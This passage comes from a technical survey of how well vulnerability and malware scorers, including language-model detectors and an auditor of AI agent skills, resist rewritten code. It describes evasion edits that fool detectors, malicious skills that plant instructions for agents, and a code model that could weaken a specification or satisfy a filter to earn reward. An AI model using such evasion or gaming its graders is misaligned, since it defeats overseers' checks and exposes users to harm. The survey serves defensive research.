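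Moser and colleagues showed how to embed a 3-SAT problem in a program so that working out exactly what the program does requires solving the problem. An analyser that could quickly work out exactly what any program does could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so no such analyser exists unless P equals NP.

Older texts often go further and assume that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* > 0 in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a new algorithm and a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

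2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>.

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The improvement may also be tiny at realistic sizes. If the constant hidden by the *O* were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every combination.

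The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't affect Moser and colleagues' argument, which relies on 3-SAT being NP-complete. The hypothesis can no longer be used to support the claim that exact static analysis must take exponential time, though Fortnow notes that its refutation doesn't make its consequences false. P versus NP is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture about algebraic circuits, VP ≠ VNP, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that problem as a "warmup" to P versus NP. Rice's and Cohen's results hold however fast computers can solve 3-SAT.

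The argument is also limited because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances of an NP-complete problem are easy. Researchers built another construct that was hard to analyse in theory, but found that a targeted shortcut defeated it with high probability. The argument also covers only exact analysis, so a one-sided scorer could avoid the problem by flagging any code it can't resolve. Moser and colleagues suggest flagging programs that show signs of obfuscation, but warn that this would catch some legitimate software that is obfuscated to protect intellectual property. They consider running the code a more promising defence.

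### Today's failures are much simpler

Moser and colleagues tested their rewrites on three computer worms that four commercial scanners had all detected. After rewriting, the scanners missed the worms in 8 of the 12 scanner-worm pairs, and a research detector based on model checking missed all three worms. But Moser and colleagues report that a simpler version of their method, without the link to 3-SAT, was already enough to defeat the detectors of the time.

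Many of the failures in the earlier sections had even simpler causes. Some came from added comments, which a scorer could delete before reading the code, and others came from gaps in CodeQL's summaries, which people can correct.

The array function from the first section is another simple case. If the array has four elements, the range-tracking scorer finds that the position can be anything up to 3, including negative numbers, and flags the function. It does the same after someone renames the variables and reverses the condition. In the repaired version, it finds a range from 0 to 3 and passes the function. Trained detectors often failed to tell flawed and repaired versions apart in real code.

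## Do cleaned inputs, broader training or certificates make scorers more robust?

One simple defence is to clean the code before the scorer reads it. Sun and colleagues tried this on the language models they had tested by removing comments and preprocessor lines, which are instructions that a C compiler acts on before compiling the rest of the code. Three of their five edits placed text there, and cleaning reduced the evasion rate of all three to zero. The other two edits, renaming and adding code that never runs, still worked.

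Sun and colleagues call cleaning a partial mitigation at best. They don't report complete resistance after cleaning, but a range for it can be calculated from their rates for single edits. New names evaded GPT-4o 31.1% of the time, and code that never runs evaded it 19.1% of the time. At least one of the two edits therefore evaded it on between 31% of functions (if the second edit worked only where the first did) and 50% (if there was no overlap). Complete resistance would be between 50% and 69%, compared with 13% without cleaning. The table applies the same calculation to all six models.

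| Detector | Complete resistance, no cleaning | Complete resistance, cleaned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 6–40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.6% | 10–37% |
| CodeAstra | 5% | 23–28% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 12% | 97–98% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 50–69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56% | 72–82% |

These estimates assume that cleaning doesn't change how a model responds to the other two edits, and they cover only edits prepared on another model. With edits optimised on StarCoder2 itself, its range drops to 51–67%. Even so, cleaning takes almost no compute, and for some models it would prevent a large part of the evasion.

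Cleaning also changes verdicts on code that nobody has tampered with, since 57% of the functions contain comments. After cleaning, Llama flagged 1,685 of the vulnerable functions, up from 1,552, while CodeAstra flagged only three more. Sun and colleagues warn that such shifts are unpredictable, but the shifts did little harm in their own figures. The false-positive rate fell by 1 to 7 percentage points for three models and rose by 1 to 2 points for two. These are net figures, though, so some correct verdicts may have become wrong.

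A more serious problem is that preprocessor lines can contain information a scorer needs. They may set a buffer's size or decide which code the compiler includes, and without them a scorer may be unable to tell whether the buffer is large enough. Running the preprocessor would keep this information, but it requires the project's build settings, which aren't available for a function extracted from its project.

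### Standard forms and slices

A scorer can clean code more thoroughly by converting it to a standard form. Replacing every name with a placeholder would stop renaming from affecting the score, and Li, Qi and colleagues found that such replacement lowered the performance of trained detectors by only about 1%. *SEMA-GUARD* (2026) describes a detector that standardises compiled code by giving uniform names to registers (the processor's small storage slots), removing comments and sorting constants into broad ranges, so that it depends less on the compiler's settings.

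Standardising can also hide a flaw. A program that writes to position 64 of a 64-byte buffer writes one byte past the end, because the last valid position is 63. A scorer that puts 63 and 64 in the same range can't tell this program from a safe one that writes to position 63. No standard form can cover every rewrite either, because comparing forms would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, and no tool can always determine that.

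Program slicing keeps only the statements that could affect a chosen part of the program. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) describes a vulnerability detector that uses slicing. The detector converts the code into a graph that records the syntax, the order in which statements can run and which values depend on which others. A language model then reads the code and writes a query that selects a suspicious path through the graph, for example from a length that a user supplies to the call that copies that many bytes. The system adds the variables on that path and every statement that influences them. A second language model sees only this slice and labels it vulnerable or safe.

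Slicing removed 68% to 91% of the code, depending on the dataset, and it always removes comments. Lekssays and colleagues then tested the detector with four kinds of rewrite taken from Risse and Böhme. On computer-generated programs like those in its training data, its F1 score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The results on code from real projects varied much more.

| Test code | Recall, PrimeVul | Precision, PrimeVul | Recall, SVEN | Precision, SVEN |
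|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or comments removed | 45.0% | 100% | 95.3% | 55.9% |
| Parameters renamed | 47.5% | 100% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Unexecuted code added | 32.5% | 100% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Body moved to another function | 67.5% | 67.5% | 86.8% | 58.6% |

The PrimeVul test had only 40 vulnerable functions, so the drop from 45.0% to 32.5% is a net loss of five detections. On SVEN, a set of real security fixes, the detector's original recall was high, but its precision implies that it also flagged about three-quarters of the safe functions. When the researchers added unexecuted code, the detector flagged far fewer functions of both kinds. Its accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 62.2%, although many of its verdicts must have changed.

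Lekssays and colleagues also rewrote the slices rather than the original code, so their test left out the slicing step, which should provide the robustness. A slicer given the rewritten program might have discarded the unexecuted code, which would make the real detector more robust than these figures suggest. The detector might also be less robust, because a rewrite could lead the first model to select the wrong path. That model already makes such mistakes on unaltered code. Three experts examined 25 cases the system had misclassified, and in 18 of them the query had targeted the wrong type of flaw or missed necessary context.

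### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing makes several randomly altered copies of the code, rather than removing parts of it. The scorer labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the verdict. An edit that relies on one exact string to fool the scorer should fail in the copies where that string has changed.

Sun and colleagues made five copies of each function, renamed up to two randomly chosen identifiers in each copy and took a vote across the model's predictions. They tested this defence against attacks that used names optimised on the target model. The evasion rate fell from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama, from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% for StarCoder2. The defence requires five times as much computation.

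Sun and colleagues conclude that optimised names tolerate small random changes. Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. The adversary changed only one name, and most copies probably still contained it. In a function with ten names, renaming two at random replaces the adversary's name with probability 0.2. The chance that this happens in at least three of the five copies is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

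The vote would then remove the adversary's name from most copies of only about 6% of functions. Changing more names in each copy would help against this edit, but the scorer would have to judge code with few of its original names.

### Training on rewritten samples

Adversarial training changes the scorer rather than its input. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on vulnerable functions altered by all five kinds of edit, plus unaltered vulnerable and harmless functions. They then optimised new strings against the retrained model, to test more than whether it remembered the old ones.

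After retraining, text in comments evaded the model 0.2% of the time, down from 42%. The evasion rate for code that never runs fell only from 87% to 68%. For new names it rose from 43% to 90%, even though the training data included renamed functions. That rate had varied by about 11 points between runs in an earlier experiment, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The share of detected functions that stayed flagged under every edit rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, but recall on unaltered code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. If an adversary used whichever edit worked, the retrained model would therefore flag about 1% of vulnerable functions. Sun and colleagues don't give its false-positive rate.

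Montaruli and colleagues had much more success with their detector of malicious Python packages. Retraining raised its recall on rewritten packages from 24.3% to 86.8%. Recall on unaltered packages stayed at about 95%, and the researchers held the false-positive rate at 1%. They also searched again for rewrites that would evade the retrained detector, but they used the same kinds of rewrite as before.

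The benefit was much smaller on real packages. Over 80 days of new releases, the retrained detector found six more disguised malicious packages than the original and two fewer undisguised ones. Montaruli and colleagues had tried ten proportions of rewritten samples on those 80 days, and only the one they chose did better than no retraining. When they used all the rewritten samples, the detector found 146 malicious packages, compared with 242 for the original. A later 37-day period is a fairer test because they had already chosen the proportion by then.

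| Training data | Malicious packages found, of 216 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Research dataset | 147 | 798 |
| With rewritten samples | 153 | 792 |
| With 80 days of real releases | 167 | 786 |
| With both | 180 | 781 |

Training on rewritten samples helped here too, but training on recent real packages helped more. When trained on both and held to a stricter false-positive limit of 0.1%, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about 2.2 false alarms a day, few enough for a registry's staff to check.

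Unit 42 used rewriting to prepare its classifier for future malware. It took malicious scripts from 2021 and earlier, had a language model rewrite them into 10,000 new versions and added these to the training data. Detection of real scripts from 2022 onwards improved by 10%. This is good evidence that rewritten samples resemble some of the changes that real malware undergoes. But Unit 42 doesn't report the retrained classifier's false-positive rate or another attack on it, so we can't tell much about how it would perform against an adversary who adapts to it.

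### Why the gains differ

Montaruli and colleagues' detector takes a list of measurements as input, and the researchers had added counts of the signs left by their own kinds of rewrite. Once training had linked those signs to malware, a new combination of the same rewrites would often still produce them. Sun and colleagues' model takes text as input, and an adversary can choose from a huge number of new strings. Sun and colleagues' search could also use the model's internal numbers, whereas Montaruli and colleagues' search could use only the detector's score.

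Both groups tested the retrained scorer on the kinds of rewrite it had trained on. Risse and Böhme had already found that training on one kind didn't help with others. *Phantomware* raises the same concern about malware detectors, especially when researchers have too few samples to produce a varied training set.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured how far protection carries over between two very different attacks. Their detector turns a Windows program into an image and receives monthly updates as malware changes. One attack used full access to the detector to make tiny changes to all the numbers in the image. The other used only the detector's score and altered the program's control flow while keeping its function. The table gives averages over five months. The researchers measured evasion on malware that every version of the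 detector had caught before the attack.

| Samples added in training | Evasion, altered image | Evasion, altered program | Recall, unaltered malware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Altered images | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Altered recent programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Altered recent and older programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

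Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. Training on altered images also failed against larger changes of the same kind. The version in the second row missed 76% of the malware when the changes were four times as large. An altered image may not correspond to any program that runs, so the 100% figures don't mean that real malware would always escape. For a defender, the more useful result is that training on altered images, a standard method in image recognition, gave no protection against working programs.

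Training on more varied samples may protect better against unseen attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained malware classifiers on samples collected while an attacking program was still learning and so trying many different approaches. The classifiers resisted both that attacker and one they had not seen in training. They did worse at first on ordinary samples, but most held up slightly better as malware changed over time. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result if the two attackers made broadly similar changes in a different order, whereas altering an image and altering a program have little in common.

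### Hand-built features and raw bytes

Some designs might resist rewriting better because of the inputs they use. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware, all trained on the same roughly 600,000 programs. One uses features that experts chose, such as which system functions a program imports. Five are neural networks that learn directly from a program's bytes. The other 24 are versions of those networks with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee against certain changes.

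Each detector received four scores from 0 to 1, and its overall score is their average. The first two are F1 scores, one on programs from the same period as the training data and one on programs from later years. The third, robustness, measures how much malware the detector still detected as attackers changed or added more bytes, up to several megabytes. The fourth measures speed. The table shows the feature-based detector and some of the others.

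| Detector | Type | Same period | Later years | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Expert features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, fixed chunks | Certified | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN, random deletion | Certified | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
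| MalConv, fixed chunks | Certified | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| NGramConv, fixed chunks | Certified | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge still matters in this field. Their evidence for features comes from a single detector, but that detector ranked first on everything except speed. BBDNN was almost as robust, but this may be less reassuring because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and much of the added content came after that point.

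The certified versions of BBDNN were less robust than the plain network, while certification helped the weak NGramConv a little. The comparison favoured the certified models because they were tested only on programs prepared against other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Ponte and colleagues left out adversarial training for a similar reason, because the fastest published method had taken 5.7 days on less than half as much data.

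All the attacks in the benchmark added content to the file or overwrote an unneeded part of it. None rewrote the program's instructions. A high robustness score therefore shows that a detector withstands these edits, but not that it withstands other changes that preserve what the program does.

### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a detector cuts a program into 12 chunks, judges each one separately and takes the majority verdict. Nine chunks look malicious and three look harmless. An adversary who changes the bytes in any two chunks can shift the vote to 7–5 at worst, so the verdict stays the same. This guarantee, called a certificate, covers every change within its limit, including attacks nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do.

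The certificate covers only changes within its limit. Inserting bytes near the start of a file shifts all the later bytes, so every chunk may change. Other certificates cover insertions and deletions, but only up to a limited number. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the chunk-based detectors did poorly because attackers added so much material from harmless programs that many chunks looked harmless. Such attacks don't contradict the certificate, because their changes exceed its limit.

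Smoothing can also produce a certificate if the random changes are noise added to the input numbers. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation *σ*, *Position* (2025) gives the guaranteed distance as

*r* = (*σ*/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where *p*₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, *p*₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *σ* is 0.3, *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₂ is 10%, then *r* is about 0.38. No change to the input numbers smaller than 0.38 in total can alter the verdict. A more decisive vote gives a larger distance.

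*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to 2,381 features of Windows programs. Its detector makes 50 copies of a program's features, hides a random fifth of the feature groups in each copy, adds noise to some of the rest and takes a vote. With 50 copies, a unanimous vote shows only that at least 93% of all possible copies would agree, at 95% confidence. Tighter bounds need many more copies. Ponte and colleagues estimated that one certified method would need about 4,000 copies per program, so they didn't measure how many verdicts it could guarantee.

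Giri and colleagues also report that their detector resisted programs altered by an automatic rewriting tool better than an ordinary classifier did. The certificate doesn't guarantee this test result, because it covers only feature changes up to a set limit, and a rewrite can change the features by any amount. They also trained the detector on partly hidden copies of malicious programs but not of harmless ones, which could teach it to treat missing features as a sign of malware.

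A certificate that only limits the size of a change is incomplete, and for vulnerable code it can also force the scorer to give a wrong verdict. The repair to the array function in the first section adds 14 characters. The semantics-preserving rewrite changes several times as many, because it renames three variables and reverses a condition. A certificate wide enough to guarantee the same verdict on the rewritten version would also guarantee it on the repaired one. The scorer would then have to flag both or pass both, and it would be wrong about one of them.

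A guarantee can instead specify which changes an adversary is able to make, however large they are. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* takes this approach. Write *P* ≤ *P*′ if the adversary can turn program *P* into *P*′, *φ*(*P*) for the program's features, *f* for the detector's score and *τ* for the score at which it raises an alert. The detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≤ *P*′,

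*f*(*φ*(*P*)) ≥ *τ* implies *f*(*φ*(*P*′)) ≥ *τ*.

The paper achieves this with 40 features that an adversary can increase but not reduce, such as the number of sections in a file, and a score that never falls when a feature rises. No amount of added content can then turn an alert into a pass. Proportions don't qualify as features because an adversary can reduce them by adding harmless text. The restriction discards a lot of information (common feature sets contain thousands of measurements), and earlier detectors of this kind lost considerable accuracy.

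The guarantee fails if the adversary can make a change that isn't on the list. For example, swapping one system call for an equivalent one lowers one count and raises another. The paper's second design, ERDALT, learns from example attacks to combine such counts, but its protection is only as complete as those examples. The 40 features also rely on the adversary being unable to edit the source code, where removing things is easy. That may be true of a criminal who buys finished malware, but not of a code model, which writes the source code itself.

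## Do running the code or proving properties of it hold up better?

A code model can change any part of the source code it writes, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere. A scorer that bases its verdict only on a record of such effects should give equivalent programs the same verdict, because programs that do the same things with the same input produce the same record.

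This works only if the record leaves out how the program achieved its effects. One program may read a file all at once and an equivalent one may read it in pieces, so their requests to the operating system differ. The more of this detail a scorer uses, the more a rewrite can affect its score.

### What a test run can miss

A test run misses any flaw that its inputs don't trigger, such as the one in the array function if no test uses a negative position. Malware can also stay inactive during a test. Some waits until another program calls a particular function, and some checks for signs that it is being observed and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

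In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of 2,961 distinct malicious Python packages either checked their surroundings in this way or kept the harmful code where an ordinary test run might not reach it. They asked GPT-5 to use run-time records from OpenSSF's Package Analysis to classify these packages and an equal number of harmless ones. Its recall was 45.2% and its precision 50.0%, so it flagged harmless packages as often as malicious ones, no better than guessing.

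PyFEX uses forced execution to get fuller records. It runs both branches of each condition and calls functions that the program never calls. When an operation fails, perhaps because a server no longer exists, PyFEX supplies a stand-in value and continues. With these records, GPT-4.1-mini reached 99.9% recall and 99.1% precision. GPT-4.1-mini is smaller than GPT-5, so most of the improvement must have come from the records.

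The 99.9% is probably inflated. The researchers ran their own tool on the original dataset, examined the tool's failures and removed 112 packages that the dataset had wrongly labelled malicious. The dataset's maintainers confirmed the corrections, but a search that starts from one tool's failures mainly removes errors that count against that tool. A 90-day trial on new PyPI releases is a better test of false alarms. PyFEX's detector flagged 222 packages, and the researchers confirmed that 212 were malicious. Two of the ten false alarms were security-testing tools containing dangerous sample code that ran only because PyFEX forced it to. The analysis takes about 75 seconds per package. Wang and colleagues did not test rewritten versions of the same packages, so their results show PyFEX's coverage but not its resistance to rewriting.

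### Following stolen data through an AI agent

Ji and colleagues, whose rewritten skills evaded most of the rule-based scanners, tested a run-time auditor, SkillDetonate, on rewritten code. SkillDetonate puts a skill in an isolated environment and has a language-model agent use it as a victim's agent would. The auditor bases its verdict on what happens in the operating system, not on whether the agent classifies the skill as malicious.

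When the agent or one of the skill's programs tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the real contents. If the marker later appears in something the agent writes, that text must have come from the sensitive file. SkillDetonate also records which programs read and write each file. Once a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file the program writes afterwards, even if the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the tracking doesn't depend on recognising the data.

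A running skill can create new instructions for the agent. SkillDetonate gives these to the agent too and keeps monitoring. It then applies two rules: data from a sensitive file must not reach an unapproved internet address, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or bring in programs from untrusted sources.

The table compares SkillDetonate's recall with that of the strongest static scanner tested, under the same kinds of rewriting and hiding as before.

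| Scorer and test set | Original | Rewritten | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate, benchmark | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Static scanner, benchmark | 64.0% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| SkillDetonate, real malicious skills | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| Static scanner, real malicious skills | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

SkillDetonate averaged 97% recall on the benchmark, with a 2% false-positive rate, and 87% recall on the real skills. The scanner did better only on unaltered real skills. A marketplace that expects no one to disguise a skill might therefore reasonably prefer the scanner, which is also faster.

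SkillDetonate may not have caught the same skills in each form, even though its averages are similar. Given its three recall figures for each set, its complete resistance could be anywhere from 71% to 96% on the real skills and from 92% to 97% on the benchmark. The low ends apply if it missed different skills in each form. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the agent can act differently from one run to the next.

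The false-positive rate is uncertain as well. The benchmark apparently had 50 harmless skills in three forms each, so 2% means three false alarms in 150 runs. The set of real skills contained only malicious ones. It also left out 81 of the 703 available skills because the researchers could not reproduce their harmful effects in the test environment. If all 81 counted as misses, recall on the unaltered real skills would be 77.5% instead of 87.6%.

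In most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was no harmful effect to observe. Other missed skills needed a server or account that the test environment lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 900-second limit. Audits took 153 seconds on average, compared with 21 for the scanner.

The rewrites in the table targeted the static scanner, not SkillDetonate. SkillDetonate also caught 89.3% of benchmark skills altered by a separate evasion method, but that method wasn't aimed at SkillDetonate either. An adversary who knew about SkillDetonate could try to make a skill behave well whenever it was being observed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this problem and aim only to reduce it, because perfect detection is impossible.

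### A run-time layer that added little

The run-time layer did much worse in a September 2026 study of Windows malware, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a detector that examines a file in stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation, as commercial antivirus products usually do. The first layer looks for known signatures. The second is a classifier that uses features of the file to estimate the probability that it is malware. The third, the run-time layer, runs the program in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer, and a transformer classifies the resulting report.

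The researchers added content to 700 malware samples without changing what the programs did. They designed these changes to evade the static classifier or a similar one, and some versions also avoided the known signatures. They counted a sample as evading the detector if any version of it got through.

The third layer, a run-time classifier, stopped few of the samples that got past the first two. It stopped almost none when trained on only 3,373 reports. Training it on 67,611 reports helped, but Ponte and colleagues still call its contribution marginal. They expect an attack on the run-time layer itself to do more damage.

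This result doesn't show that rewriting fooled the run-time classifier. The added content never ran, so the emulator's reports should have been much the same before and after the rewriting. The classifier would probably have missed many of the original programs too, but the static layer had caught them first. If so, the classifier's misses reflect ordinary inaccuracy.

### Why the two results differ

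SkillDetonate runs every skill, but most versions of the Windows detector don't run every program. In those versions, the static classifier can clear a program by itself. If *p* is the estimated probability of malware and *δ* a chosen threshold, the detector

- passes the program if *p* ≤ *δ*,
- flags it if *p* ≥ 1 − *δ*,
- runs it in the emulator otherwise.

If the added content lowers a program's estimate to 2%, a detector with the study's largest threshold, about 3.7%, passes the program without running it, while one with the smallest, 0.01%, sends it to the emulator.

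Ponte and colleagues compared this design with one in which the static classifier can flag a program but can't clear it. Two of the detectors used the same trained classifiers and differed only in this respect. The one that couldn't clear programs early was more robust in nearly every setting, which is good evidence that the way programs pass between layers affects robustness. It was also about ten times slower, averaging over four seconds per program, because every harmless program had to go through the emulator.

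However, sending more programs to the emulator did not always help. Among the detectors that could clear programs early, robustness was highest at intermediate thresholds. Very small thresholds left more decisions to the run-time classifier, which was less accurate than the static one.

The evidence on rules and learned models is less direct. SkillDetonate's rules follow data from a sensitive file to its destination. When Ji and colleagues removed this tracking and judged only the final operation, average recall fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills read sensitive files or use the internet, and theft can be distinguished only by the connection between the two.

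The Windows classifier has no such rule and instead learns from examples which reports tend to come from malware. It reads at most 512 tokens of each processed report, and the evidence of harm may lie beyond that limit. Harmless and malicious programs can also produce similar reports. PyFEX also used a learned model to judge its records, with excellent results, but those records covered much more of each program's code and showed where the data came from.

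None of these studies compared a rule with a learned model on the same records, so they can't show which is better. They are more consistent with the view that a run-time scorer works well if every program is run and the record shows the harmful connection. Irrelevant details of the run can't affect a rule, but someone has to define the harm in advance. Ji and colleagues excluded attacks that work by deceiving the user, which their two rules don't cover.

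### Tests that trigger a flaw

For a vulnerability, a test can define the harm by supplying an input that triggers the flaw and checking whether the program misbehaves. A test for the array function could call it with position −1 while a memory checker checks for reads outside the array. The test would correctly fail both the original function and its semantics-preserving rewrite, and pass the repaired version.

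Someone has to find the triggering input first, and rewriting the code can make that harder, as it did for the AI agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. So a scorer that has to devise its own attack is less robust than one that already has a working one.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) used existing attacks to test 319 patches that a language model wrote from a simple prompt. The paper gives the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another. The model made five attempts to patch each of 64 known flaws in Java projects, and one attempt was lost to a technical problem. Each patch had to compile, stop the attack and pass the project's own tests.

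| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 79 | 24.8% |
| Compiled, but failed both the attack test and the project's tests | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passed the project's tests, but the attack still worked | 33 | 10.3% |
| Stopped the attack, but failed the project's tests | 1 | 0.3% |

Of the 112 patches that the projects' own tests would have accepted, 33 (29%) still left the code open to attack. The problem was worst for flaws in access permissions, where 7 of 20 patches passed the ordinary tests but did not stop the attack. Current models would probably write better patches, but the projects' own tests would be no better at catching the bad ones.

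Passing the attack test doesn't prove a patch is safe either. Suppose a patch makes the array function reject only position −1. The patch passes the test, but the function still reads memory outside the array when given position −2. An attack can also fail because the test environment lacks something the attack needs, or because the attacker ran out of time. The 24.8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that removed the flaw and kept the program working, assuming the tests themselves had no errors.

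Some flaws cause no failure that a general tool can recognise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. An online shop that shows one customer another customer's order may never crash or read outside an array. A test can detect this bug only if the tester knows who is allowed to see an order.

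### Proving that a flaw is absent

A mathematical proof covers every input, but it needs a specification of exactly what must hold and a model of how the computer executes the program. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

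For the array function, the specification could be that whenever `array` has `len` elements, the function reads only positions *p* with 0 ≤ *p* < `len`, whatever the value of `index`. The repaired version satisfies this. The original doesn't, because it can read position −1, and neither does any rewrite that keeps the flaw. A grader that accepts only code proved to meet the specification is therefore a one-sided scorer. It rejects every rewrite that keeps this flaw, but it may also reject safe code. A proof for one version may also need changes to work for a rewrite.

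The guarantee depends on the specification. If someone adds the assumption that `index` is never negative, the vulnerable function satisfies the specification too. A code model that wrote both the program and the specification could earn a reward this way without removing the flaw. The proof also doesn't apply if another part of the program supplies the wrong value for `len`.

Until recently, proving properties of existing software took too much expert work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected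 for years.

The project turned existing tests into specifications. A test normally shows only that a program did not crash on the inputs someone tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because even a 100-byte input has 256<sup>100</sup> possible values. The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), produced 180 million lines of proof.

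The proofs don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the 239 programs never use. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, a model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. A version compiled for another processor would need its own proof. The property concerns crashes and similar failures, so a library could satisfy it and still return wrong answers or leak private data.

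Other projects have relaxed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went beyond crashes and used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal, including that its encryption can protect earlier messages if an attacker later steals a key. Agents can write the specifications under human guidance, but the system accepts a proof only if it fits the approved specification. Keeping the approved specification separate from the proof would also help stop a code model from weakening the specification to earn a reward.

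The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines, which people don't need to read because a checker verifies them. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that the checker can't verify. An error there could make a correct proof misleading. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that, as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification and model is becoming the main difficulty.

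Users can also misunderstand how much of a product the proofs cover. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company concerned, describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong results because of a bug in an internal component. Bhargavan (2026), whose company produces verified software, agrees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should explain exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under which assumptions.

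### Resistance, gaps and cost

| Design | What it resists | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner for skills | Little, once someone rewrites a skill to evade it | Rewritten or hidden malicious content | 21 seconds per skill |
| SkillDetonate | The rewriting and hiding tested so far | Harm that doesn't occur during the run or falls outside its rules | 153 seconds per skill |
| Layered Windows detector | Some added content, especially if only the last layer can clear a program | Programs that the static layer clears or the run-time classifier misjudges | From under a second to over 4 seconds per program |
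| PyFEX with a language model | Inactive code and checks for observation; not tested on rewritten versions | Harmful code that it can't decrypt | About 75 seconds per package |
| Test with a known attack | Any rewrite that the same input still triggers | Other inputs and other flaws | A working attack and a program that runs |
| Machine-checked proof | Every rewrite, for the property in the specification | Anything outside the specification and model | A trusted specification and often a very long proof |

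Run-time checks are practical for a marketplace that examines each skill once, but training requires many more checks. Each of Le and colleagues' training runs graded about 262,000 programs. At 153 seconds per program, grading one run would take about 464 days of computer time, or 11 hours on 1,000 computers. At the static scanner's speed, it would take 64 days of computer time. Ji and colleagues suggest using static scanning as a fast first filter. For a grader, the filter should be able to reject code but not approve it, because a code model could otherwise learn to satisfy the filter and avoid the run-time check. A filter limited in this way would save little time once most programs pass it.
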